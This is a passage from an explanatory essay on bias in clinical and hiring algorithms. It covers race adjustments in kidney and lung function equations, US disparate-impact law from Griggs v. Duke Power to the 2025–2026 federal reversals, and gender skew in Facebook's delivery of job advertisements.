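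The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This result is much better than the one Amsterdam got from reweighting, and it supports Weerts's advice to find the cause of a gap before correcting it. But like Amsterdam's encouraging tests, it came from past records, so it does not show whether patients' health later improved.

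*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for finding such problems by comparing possible labels by race before anyone builds a full model. In a test on the same cost problem, a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the less biased label. Researchers still have to think of the better label and collect data on it before the method can identify it.

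A better label also leaves much of the original inequality in place. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) points out that even if the algorithm offered places fairly, enrolment would still depend on whether staff can reach a patient, whether she trusts them, and whether they speak her language. It recommends that hospitals regularly compare who has enrolled with who is ill. The count of chronic conditions understates illness in patients who rarely see a doctor, because they have fewer diagnoses on record. The number of places also stays the same, so most patients get the same care as before and face the same obstacles that made it unequal.

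### The race multiplier in kidney tests

Kidneys filter waste from the blood. The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the volume they filter each minute, in millilitres, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate it from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Creatinine builds up when the kidneys fail, but it is also higher in people with more muscle.

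From 2009 many American laboratories used an equation known as CKD-EPI. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it was:

**Estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁹ × 0.993ᵃᵍᵉ, then × 1.159 if he is Black**

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5, the first part gives 141 × 0.194 × 0.656, or 17.9. If the laboratory recorded him as Black, it multiplied this by 1.159 and reported 20.8.

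That difference could delay a transplant. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, American patients can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney once their GFR falls below 20. A white man with this blood test could start at once, but a Black man with the same result would have to wait until his score before the race adjustment fell to about 17.3, since 17.3 × 1.159 is about 20. If his kidney function declined by two points a year, he would start about 16 months later than the white man.

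Researchers added the multiplier to make the estimate more accurate. In studies that measured GFR directly, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same kidney function, and researchers commonly attributed this to greater muscle mass. An equation that ignored the difference would have made many Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were. Doctors might then have diagnosed disease in healthy people, or withheld medicines that are unsafe for people with failing kidneys.

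*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (2023) still defends the multiplier, again on grounds of calibration. It argues that under the 2009 equation, an estimate of 75 corresponded to essentially the same measured kidney function in Black patients as in others.

### How the adjustment came to look discriminatory

Critics accepted that the studies had found a difference in averages but objected to applying it to individuals. A slight Black woman and a muscular Black man got the same 15.9% increase. The increase was supposed to account for muscle, but it was based on race rather than on a measurement of the patient's muscle.

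*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (2023) reports the further concern that hospitals had no standard way to decide who counted as Black and that the equation had no category for people of mixed race. A man with one Black and one white parent could get an estimate of 17.9 or 20.8 depending on which race a receptionist had entered. Critics also worried that the multiplier could delay diagnosis, referral to a specialist and transplantation when it made a patient's kidneys look healthier than they were.

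Several American medical institutions began to reconsider the multiplier in 2019. The next year the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, which spent ten months comparing 26 ways to estimate GFR and heard testimony from patients, doctors and trainees. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* (2022) lists the task force's six criteria, which included accuracy against measured GFR as well as the consequences for care and whether an approach put patients first.

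*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) reports that some specialists saw dropping race from the calculation as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought a yes-or-no race variable lacked scientific merit.

In September 2021 the task force recommended that every American laboratory immediately adopt a new CKD-EPI equation, which researchers had fitted again without race. For the same group of men, it is:

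**Estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁰ × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ**

The 60-year-old man now gets 19.2, whatever his race. Removing the multiplier from the old equation would have given him 17.9, the lower of the two old results. Because the new result falls between the old ones, Black patients reach the transplant threshold earlier than before and other patients reach it slightly later.

### Giving back waiting time

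The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, required race-free estimates for new registrations from 27 July 2022. That did not help Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time might have started too late. So from January 2023 the network required hospitals to look for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier and to apply for the missing time on their behalf.

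By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, two years on average, according to figures from the United Network for Organ Sharing that the Associated Press reported. Corrections to software usually apply only to later cases, but this one also compensated people for earlier decisions. The correction depended on old blood tests that showed when a patient would have qualified. It came too late for people who had died waiting, and it could not by itself help patients whom doctors had never referred for a transplant.

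### New errors in kidney estimates

The 2021 study that introduced the new equation, led by Lesley Inker, compared both equations' estimates with directly measured GFR. The table shows the median errors.

| | 2009 equation, with race | 2021 equation, without race |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 3.7 too high | 3.6 too low |
| Other participants | 0.5 too high | 3.9 too high |

The typical error for Black participants stayed the same size but changed direction, while the error for everyone else grew. The difference between the groups' errors increased from 3.2 points to 7.5, so defenders of the multiplier are right that the same estimate now corresponds to a different level of kidney function in each group. But there was already a slight difference before, and the old error made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were.

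Whether the trade-off is fair depends on how each error affects patients. Overestimating kidney function can delay treatment and a place on the transplant list. Underestimating it can lead to a needless diagnosis, a reduced dose of a medicine, or the rejection of a healthy potential kidney donor. The new equation makes delay less likely for Black patients but underestimates their kidney function more often, and it makes delay somewhat more likely for everyone else.

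These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty in any one result. Inker's team counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 30% of measured GFR, and at least 85% of estimates met that standard with either equation. An estimate of 19.2 counts as accurate if measured GFR is anywhere from about 15 to 27.

*Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) suggests that the lower estimates rarely deprive Black patients of diabetes drugs or reduce their doses, as some had feared. The effect was minimal in 300 real patients and 10,000 simulated ones. This does not establish that the effect would also be minimal for medicines with a narrower margin between a useful and a harmful dose.

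*Retaining Race* also criticises the speed of the change, arguing that it prevented any debate. By late October 2022, about 70% of recent laboratory reports in one large American database used the new equation. Standardised software made the quick switch possible, just as it had earlier spread the multiplier.

A blood test for another substance, cystatin C, may reduce the conflict, because cystatin C depends less on muscle than creatinine does. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025) compares race-free equations that use creatinine, cystatin C or both. It also notes that the Black participants whose data were used to develop the American equations were African Americans, while a European consortium recruited Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo. A hospital in Abidjan that applied the American multiplier would have assumed that its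 patients had the same average muscle mass, diet and health as Black people in the United States.

### Who gains and loses from race-free lung tests

Lung specialists have made a similar change. They measure how much air a patient can blow out and compare it with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) explains that international equations published in 2012 had separate expected values for four racial or ethnic groups, partly because studies had found 12% to 15% lower lung function in Black people than in comparable white people.

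Suppose the equations predict 4 litres for a white man and 3.5 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. If each blows out 3.2 litres, the white man reaches 80% of his predicted value and the Black man 91%, so the Black man looks healthier even though their measurements are the same. The adjustment is appropriate if the lower average among Black people is harmless variation, but if polluted air or childhood poverty caused part of it, the equations treat damage as normal.

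The American Thoracic Society now recommends race-neutral equations. When *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023) applied them to past lung function tests, the number of Black people classified as having a restrictive impairment (lungs that hold too little air) rose by nearly 40%. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026), from a hospital system that serves many poor patients, found fewer normal results among Black patients and more among white and Hispanic patients.

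*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) examined whether such changes were right by following patients over time. Black patients reclassified from normal to abnormal had later lung function much like that of Black patients whose results were abnormal under both equations. White patients reclassified from abnormal to normal resembled white patients whose results were normal under both. This supports the new classifications, although all the patients came from one medical centre.

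In *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, Diao, He and colleagues (2024) estimated that switching equations nationwide could raise annual disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and lower payments to white veterans by about $0.5 billion. Eligibility for certain jobs could change for about 2.3 million people. The old and new equations predicted symptoms, illness and death about equally well, so accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer either.

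The same change can both help and harm one person. A Black veteran whose result becomes abnormal may qualify for compensation and see a specialist sooner. He may also fail the medical exam for a firefighting job, or a surgeon may consider his lungs too weak for a cancer operation. A white man whose result becomes normal may lose compensation but qualify for a job.

### Whether the standard changed or only the facts

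A ban on using race as an input would have allowed the care-management score, which ignored race but led to sicker Black patients being passed over. A rule that a score must mean the same thing in every group would have favoured keeping the kidney multiplier. Hospitals most need to know whether a score measures what patients need and what happens to patients when it is wrong, and they cannot learn either from these rules.

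The evidence suggests that specialists removed the multiplier from the kidney equation only partly because it was inaccurate. They did learn more about its errors and the delays it could cause. But the new equation's typical error is as large as the old one's for Black patients and larger for other patients, so accuracy alone would have given them little reason to switch. The task force also gave weight to the direction of the errors, the testimony of patients, and the objection to sorting people by race at all.

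That makes the episode fairly good evidence that a profession's standard of fairness can change in little more than a decade. In 2009 a separate adjustment for Black patients was considered a way to serve them accurately, but by 2021 the leading American kidney organisations wanted it removed. Some specialists disagreed, and the critics' main statistical point about calibration still holds.

### Federal rules on race in clinical tools

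In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under the Affordable Care Act barring discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". According to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, HHS chose this broad term to cover the range of tools in use. In its comments, the American Hospital Association had asked HHS not to deter beneficial uses of such algorithms.

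The rule, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then act to reduce the risk of discrimination. This clearly covers a kidney equation with a race multiplier. The care-management algorithm would be identified only because it used age and sex, and a hospital that checked only those inputs could miss the problem with race. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

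Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology said that year that a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance had made enforcement harder to predict. In June 2026, after a court struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity, HHS said it would continue to enforce its protections against racial discrimination.

A separate federal transparency rule requires developers of certified health-record software to supply a "model card" for predictive tools. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares the card to a nutrition label. The federal office in charge has proposed abolishing this requirement and, according to the law firm Reed Smith, cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. Without the card, a hospital could find it harder to discover that a score for "need" actually predicts cost.

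The largest change came in July 2026, when HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The director of its civil rights office said it would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, the change applies only to Title VI and also removes a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups.

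This change most affects cases like the cost label, since nothing suggests that anyone chose it to disadvantage Black patients. Correcting it did not require selecting patients by race either. Obermeyer and colleagues needed records of race to discover the problem, but neither the original algorithm nor the corrected one used race as an input.

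## American discrimination law from 1971 to 2026

A 1971 Supreme Court case about a power station largely shaped the disparate-impact liability that HHS ended in July 2026. For about half a century afterward, rules were judged under American law by their effects as well as the intentions behind them. Since April 2025, the federal government has been abandoning the effects test.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

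Until 1965 the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, took effect on 2 July 1965. On that day the company began to require passing scores on two general aptitude tests, as well as a high-school diploma, for jobs in the better departments. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

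Duke Power had never studied whether the diploma or the tests it required predicted good work, and white employees hired before the diploma rule did their jobs well without a diploma. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously for the Black workers in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), holding that Title VII also bans practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless business necessity justifies them.

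A disparate impact claim now has three steps. The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer (2026) gives the example of an employer who requires workers to be able to lift 100 pounds.

1. **Disparity.** The applicant identifies a practice and shows that it excludes one group disproportionately. Suppose 80% of the men who apply to a warehouse can lift 100 pounds, but only 20% of the women.
2. **Business necessity.** The employer must show that the job requires it. If the heaviest box weighs 50 pounds, the employer loses.
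3. **Less harmful alternative.** If some boxes do weigh 100 pounds, the applicant can still win by showing that a hoist would serve the employer equally well and that the employer refuses to use one.

The applicant does not have to prove that the employer wanted to keep women out. But she cannot win on the disparity alone, because the employer may keep the requirement if workers must lift 100-pound boxes and there is no workable hoist.

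### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which included a rule of thumb for the first step, showing disparate impact. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as New York's auditors of hiring software do. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of that impact.

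The exam that New Haven, Connecticut, gave to firefighters who wanted to become lieutenants in 2003 shows how the calculation works.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 43 | 19 | 15 |
| Passed | 25 | 6 | 3 |
| Pass rate | 58% | 32% | 20% |
| Ratio to the white pass rate | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Both ratios are well below 0.8, so the Black and Hispanic candidates could have met the first step.

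The ratio can mislead when the numbers are very small or very large. An employer who hires five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, but if one of those jobs had gone to a woman instead of a man, the rates would be equal. An employer who hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women has an acceptable ratio of 0.84, although chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Under the guidelines, investigators should allow for both problems. The result also depends on whether investigators count passes or failures. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a test, the ratio is 0.92, but the second group fails five times as often.

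Developers often use the 0.8 threshold as a bias test for software. In law it has only ever been a guide to the first step. A tool with a ratio of 0.7 may be lawful if it measures something the job requires, and a tool with a ratio of 0.9 may still be unlawful.

### How courts and Congress changed the test

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made these claims much harder to win. Salmon canneries in Alaska employed mostly Filipino and Alaska Native workers on the canning line and mostly white workers in better-paid jobs. The Court held, five to four, that this imbalance proved little, because the racial makeup of the better-paid jobs should be compared with that of the people qualified for them. Workers also had to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity. The employer no longer had to prove that the practice was necessary, only to offer evidence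 that it served legitimate goals in a significant way. The workers then had to prove that it did not.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 put disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. Employers again had to prove that a practice was job-related and consistent with business necessity. Workers still had to identify the practice that caused the disparity, unless they could show that the parts of a selection process could not be separated. The Act also banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex.

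The text of Title VI, the part of the 1964 Act that covers federally funded programmes, does not mention effects. Federal officials addressed them in model regulations of December 1964, more than six years before *Griggs*. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a woman challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce the regulations on effects, which left enforcement to federal agencies. It did not decide whether the policy was discriminatory, though O'Neil writes in *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'* (2026), an opinion piece for the conservative Daily Signal, that the Court "struck down her claim".

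The New Haven exam reached the Supreme Court in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city had discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. The Court ruled for them, five to four. It held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate impact case. Ratios of 0.54 and 0.34 were not enough, because they did not show whether the exam was job-related or whether a better one existed. The ruling left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

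Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later. The Court had held in 1976 that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids only intentional discrimination. Scalia doubted that the government could pass laws that push employers to treat people differently by race if it may not do so itself.

Six years later the Court instead extended disparate impact to housing. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), Texas was accused of concentrating tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city neighbourhoods. The Court held, again by five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows claims based on a policy's effects. It also required plaintiffs to show that a policy caused the statistical disparity, partly to avoid pushing developers and officials towards quotas.

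In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not give applicants an advantage because of their race. The ruling covered deliberate preferences, not neutral rules with unequal effects, but it strengthened the argument that equal protection means ignoring race. Federal lawyers soon applied that argument to disparate impact.

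### The reversal from April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and told the Attorney General to begin repealing the Title VI regulations that prohibit discriminatory effects. The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using disparate impact in their own enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

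The first major rule followed on 10 December 2025, when the Justice Department's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* deleted the ban on running a funded programme in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It also deleted a provision that allowed, and sometimes required, grant recipients to take affirmative action. The department did not invite public comment, relying on an exception for rules about grants. *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the department will no longer investigate claims of discriminatory effect.

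The rule's direct effect may be small. The Justice Department described its enforcement since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic". It counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews of every kind from 2020 to 2024, roughly one for every 200 grants it made over four years. But those figures would not show policy changes that some recipients may have made because an investigation was possible.

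The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then removed the "effects test" from its lending regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in a rule published on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. The regulation had recognised this test, modelled on *Griggs*, since 1977. Under the test, a neutral lending practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that a less unequal practice could not meet as well. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* sets out the old and new wording.

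Suppose a car lender rejects everyone who has never owned a home, and far more white than Black applicants have owned one. The old regulation would have required the lender to show that it needed the rule, but under the new one the rule is unlawful only if the lender adopted or applied it intending to favour or exclude a group. The CFPB also barred commercial lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join special credit programmes for disadvantaged borrowers.

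In June 2026 the Department of Transportation removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations to match the Justice Department's. In employment law, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded on 9 June that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact under Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked for the opinion.

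Under the opinion, disparate impact is a tool "to smoke out intentional discrimination", according to the Center for Workplace Compliance's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026). Employers would need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. That comes close to the *Wards Cove* standard, which Congress rejected in 1991. A court could accept the opinion's standard only by finding the 1991 text unconstitutional or by reading "business necessity" very loosely.

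On 29 June the EEOC also withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Employers could previously defend themselves against discrimination claims by showing that they had relied on those guidelines in good faith, but Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that they no longer can. On 23 July the Education Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations (Ma, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

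The EEOC took two further votes on 8 December 2026. It approved a rule rescinding its guidelines on selecting employees, including the four-fifths guideline (SHRM, *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines*, 2026). The EEOC says the rule does not affect how other agencies use the Uniform Guidelines (National Law Review). The commission also voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The reporting requirement had covered tens of thousands of companies (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026).

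### What remains of disparate impact

Agencies can repeal their own regulations but not statutes, so the reversal has gone further in some fields than in others.

| Field | Main federal law | Can people still bring claims about effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | Yes. Congress put them in the statute in 1991. |
| Housing and mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Yes, under the 2015 Supreme Court ruling. |
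| Other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's interpretation. |
| Federally funded programmes | Title VI | No. Private claims ended in 2001, and major agencies have now given up theirs. |

In employment, the June opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, so employers can still lose disparate impact cases. The lawsuit against Workday is proceeding on such claims. But private plaintiffs must now pay for the statistics and experts that the EEOC might once have supplied, and employers will probably use the government's constitutional argument in their defense.

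The law on credit is less certain. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the CFPB's rule. It argues that the rule contradicts the statute, that the 32 days the bureau allowed for comment were too few, and that the bureau responded inadequately to the more than 60,000 comments it received. The National Consumer Law Center overstates its case when it says the text of the credit law "definitively supports" claims about effects. In *Inclusive Communities* the Court relied on phrases in the employment and housing laws that refer to consequences, such as a ban on acts that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the credit law has no such phrase. The Center's better evidence is that congressional committees wrote in the 1970s that they intended the effects test to apply, and that eight federal agencies agreed in 1994.

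In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Justice Department cites the decision to argue that agencies had no power to extend Title VI to discriminatory effects. The decision also means that a judge need not accept the CFPB's new interpretation of the credit law.

At least one court has ruled in line with the government's new direction. In September 2026, a federal judge permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain Title VI disparate-impact requirements against Louisiana entities (Dickerson, 2026, *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*).

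State law can fill some of the gaps. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, warns lenders that state lending laws may still make them liable for disparate impact. New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders of this, and Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. The car lender in the example could therefore face a claim in some states but not others.

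### Equal treatment or attention to effects

Supporters of the reversal define discrimination as treating someone differently because of race or sex. Trump's order calls for people to be treated under the law as individuals, not as components of a racial or other group. On this view, an employer who honestly applies one rule to everyone treats them fairly, even if outcomes differ between groups.

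Critics also argue that liability for effects leads to quotas, because an employer cannot be sure that a court will accept its test as necessary, and proving it takes expensive studies. The cheapest protection, they say, is to select racial groups at similar rates, which means choosing people partly by race. The Justice Department says the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to do this. O'Neil makes a similar complaint about earlier federal guidance on school discipline, which in his account treated unequal punishment rates as evidence of discrimination even if some pupils had caused more trouble than others.

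New Haven's decision to discard an exam because of the race of the people who passed shows that the pressure is real. The law already contained some protection against quotas. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that this final result made up for any problem with the exam. The Court disagreed, because promoting other Black candidates did nothing for those whom an unnecessary exam had eliminated. An employer therefore could not defend a bad test with a quota, but matching numbers still helped, because under the Uniform Guidelines federal agencies were not usually supposed to examine each step of a process whose overall result was balanced. How often employers hired by race for this reason is hard to establish, since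 those who did had reason to hide it.

Defenders of disparate impact point first to the harm a rule does to the people it excludes. Duke Power's diploma requirement kept most Black men in North Carolina out of good jobs without giving the company better workers, and those men would have lost just as much whatever the managers' motives. Defenders also argue that motives are easy to hide. In *Inclusive Communities*, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that liability for effects helps to counteract "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus".

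The two sides interpret the figures on school discipline differently. Ma reports that Black pupils are more likely than others to be suspended or expelled. Education Week (2026) quotes a post in which Education Secretary Linda McMahon said that the repeal lets teachers control their classrooms "without fearing weaponized antidiscrimination laws". The National Center for Youth Law (2026) and other civil rights groups replied that the repeal would "clear the way for discrimination" and objected that the public had no chance to comment. Under the three-step test, if a school suspended pupils for "defiance", for example, and most of those suspended were Black, investigators could check whether suspension kept better order than the alternatives.

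When the Justice Department wrote its rule, it answered the argument about hidden motives by saying that lawyers can still use unequal outcomes as evidence of intent, though it accepted that repeal could "leave some problems unaddressed". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about pointless policies that nobody adopted out of prejudice. Defenders of *Griggs* think it unfair to keep such a policy once its effects are known, while the Justice Department does not consider it discrimination.

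Since *Griggs*, the major Supreme Court decisions on disparate impact have mostly been decided five to four, and the reversal began with a change of president. This history is strong evidence that a country's official standard of fairness can change within one lifetime. It is weaker evidence about what most Americans consider fair, because court votes and executive orders do not measure public opinion.

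### Algorithms without a motive

The choice between these standards matters more for software, because software can exclude people in ways that nobody decided on. Suppose a lender trains a model on applicants' spending, and the model learns to lower the scores of people who use certain shops, most of whose customers are Black. If the shops were only a few of thousands of inputs, the lender's staff might not know about them, and there would be no motive to prove. Under the new credit rule, such a proxy is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it intending to treat a group differently.

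Intentional discrimination requires more than knowing that a policy will disadvantage a group. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state's preference for military veterans in government jobs, although 98% of the veterans were men. The legislators knew the preference would exclude women, but the Court held that they had adopted it "in spite of" this effect and not "because of" it. By the same reasoning, a lender that discovers a racial gap in its model's results and keeps the model because it is profitable has probably not discriminated intentionally. A lender that never tests its model faces even less risk of being found to have done so, because it has no test results showing that it knew of a gap.

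The three steps would have applied well to the care-management score that predicted cost. The disparity was the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score, and saving money was a legitimate purpose. But the label that combined health with cost was a less harmful alternative, and a hospital that refused to use it would have had to explain why. Under a test that required proof of intent, the case would have ended at the start.

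Intent is sometimes easier to prove with software than with people. If iTutorGroup's program contained the age limits that the EEOC alleged, they were written down, as a recruiter's private prejudice would not be. Intent is harder to prove when a model learns its rules from data, and employers and lenders are now buying such models.

The standard also affects which corrections are lawful. Under the 1991 ban on separate cutoffs, an American employer could not adjust a hiring test's results by sex, a correction researchers made to the Austrian model. Reweighting is a harder case because developers use group membership to train the model, but the finished model applies the same formula to everyone. Changing a bad label, as researchers did with the care-management score, raises the fewest objections, because an employer who believes in equal treatment and one who worries about effects could both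 accept it.

Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, opposed its new enforcement plan partly because AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases", according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Bloomberg Government advises that the Justice Department's opinion is no "free pass" for employers to stop monitoring their hiring tests. Monitoring can reveal a problem before an applicant sues, but employers who respond by changing the results risk breaking the law, as New Haven did.

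### Guidance on AI

The federal government has revised its advice on AI as well as its regulations. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction did not mention bias or fairness, so the changes required to the framework's material on them depended on how broadly NIST interpreted it.

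On 9 December 2026 NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of "artificial intelligence". The term usually means a system far more capable than people, but federal agencies now also use it for ordinary business software. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, uses it in a guide for examiners that covers credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service.

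The Education Department has withdrawn its guidance on bias in AI, as Education Week reported in December 2026. The guidance had advised schools on how existing civil rights law applied to the software they used.

Colorado had gone further than any federal agency. A 2024 state law required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. It counted unlawful differences in impact as discrimination, as well as unlawful differences in treatment. The law would have made companies look for discrimination in advance, whereas a disparate impact claim normally begins only after someone has lost a job or a loan. Legislators postponed the duty to June 2026, then repealed it in May, before it took effect. Colorado's general discrimination laws still apply to decisions made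 with software, but a rejected applicant who wants to use them must first find out that software was involved.

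## Facebook job advertisements under European equality law

Software that decides who sees a job advertisement can exclude people without their ever learning that the job existed. Facebook, which Meta owns, is a well-studied example because it removed one known source of bias in 2019 and researchers then measured the bias that remained.

That first bias came from targeting, the advertiser's choice of who may see an advertisement. In 2016 ProPublica's reporters bought housing advertisements on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". The ACLU and others later filed charges with the EEOC against Facebook and ten employers over job advertisements that only men could see. To settle several lawsuits, Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop American advertisers from targeting job, housing or credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode. It later extended the restrictions to Canada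 and the EU, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 article by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

### How neutral targeting produces a skewed audience

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues showed that an advertisement can reach mostly one sex even when the advertiser targets everyone. The skew arises in delivery, when Facebook decides who in the targeted audience sees the advertisement.

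Each time Facebook has space to show a user an advertisement, it holds an auction among the advertisers whose audience includes her. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

**Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality**

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a garage bids €2 for a click on its advertisement for a mechanic, and Facebook predicts that men have a 2% chance of clicking and women 1.5%. Leaving ad quality aside, the advertisement is worth 4 cents in an auction for a man and 3 cents in one for a woman. If the best rival advertisement is always worth 3.5 cents, the garage wins every auction for men and loses every auction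 for women, even though women's predicted chance of clicking is three-quarters that of men. Predictions and rival advertisements vary from user to user, so the split is rarely this extreme, but an auction can turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a large difference in who sees a job advertisement.

Prices can have the same effect even when the predictions for men and women are the same. Suppose men and women are equally likely to click, so the garage's advertisement is worth 4 cents for both. If other companies compete harder for women and the best rival advertisement is worth 4.5 cents in those auctions, the garage again reaches only men. Anja Lambrecht and others had suspected this effect after their advertisements for science and technology education reached more men, although women clicked on them more often. Ali and colleagues tested this by running identical advertisements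 with budgets from $1 to $50 a day. The audience was over 55% men with the smallest budgets and under 45% men with the largest.

They then kept the budget and target audience the same and varied the content. The people shown an advertisement for bodybuilding were more than 75% men, and those shown one for cosmetics were more than 90% women. Most of the difference came from the picture.

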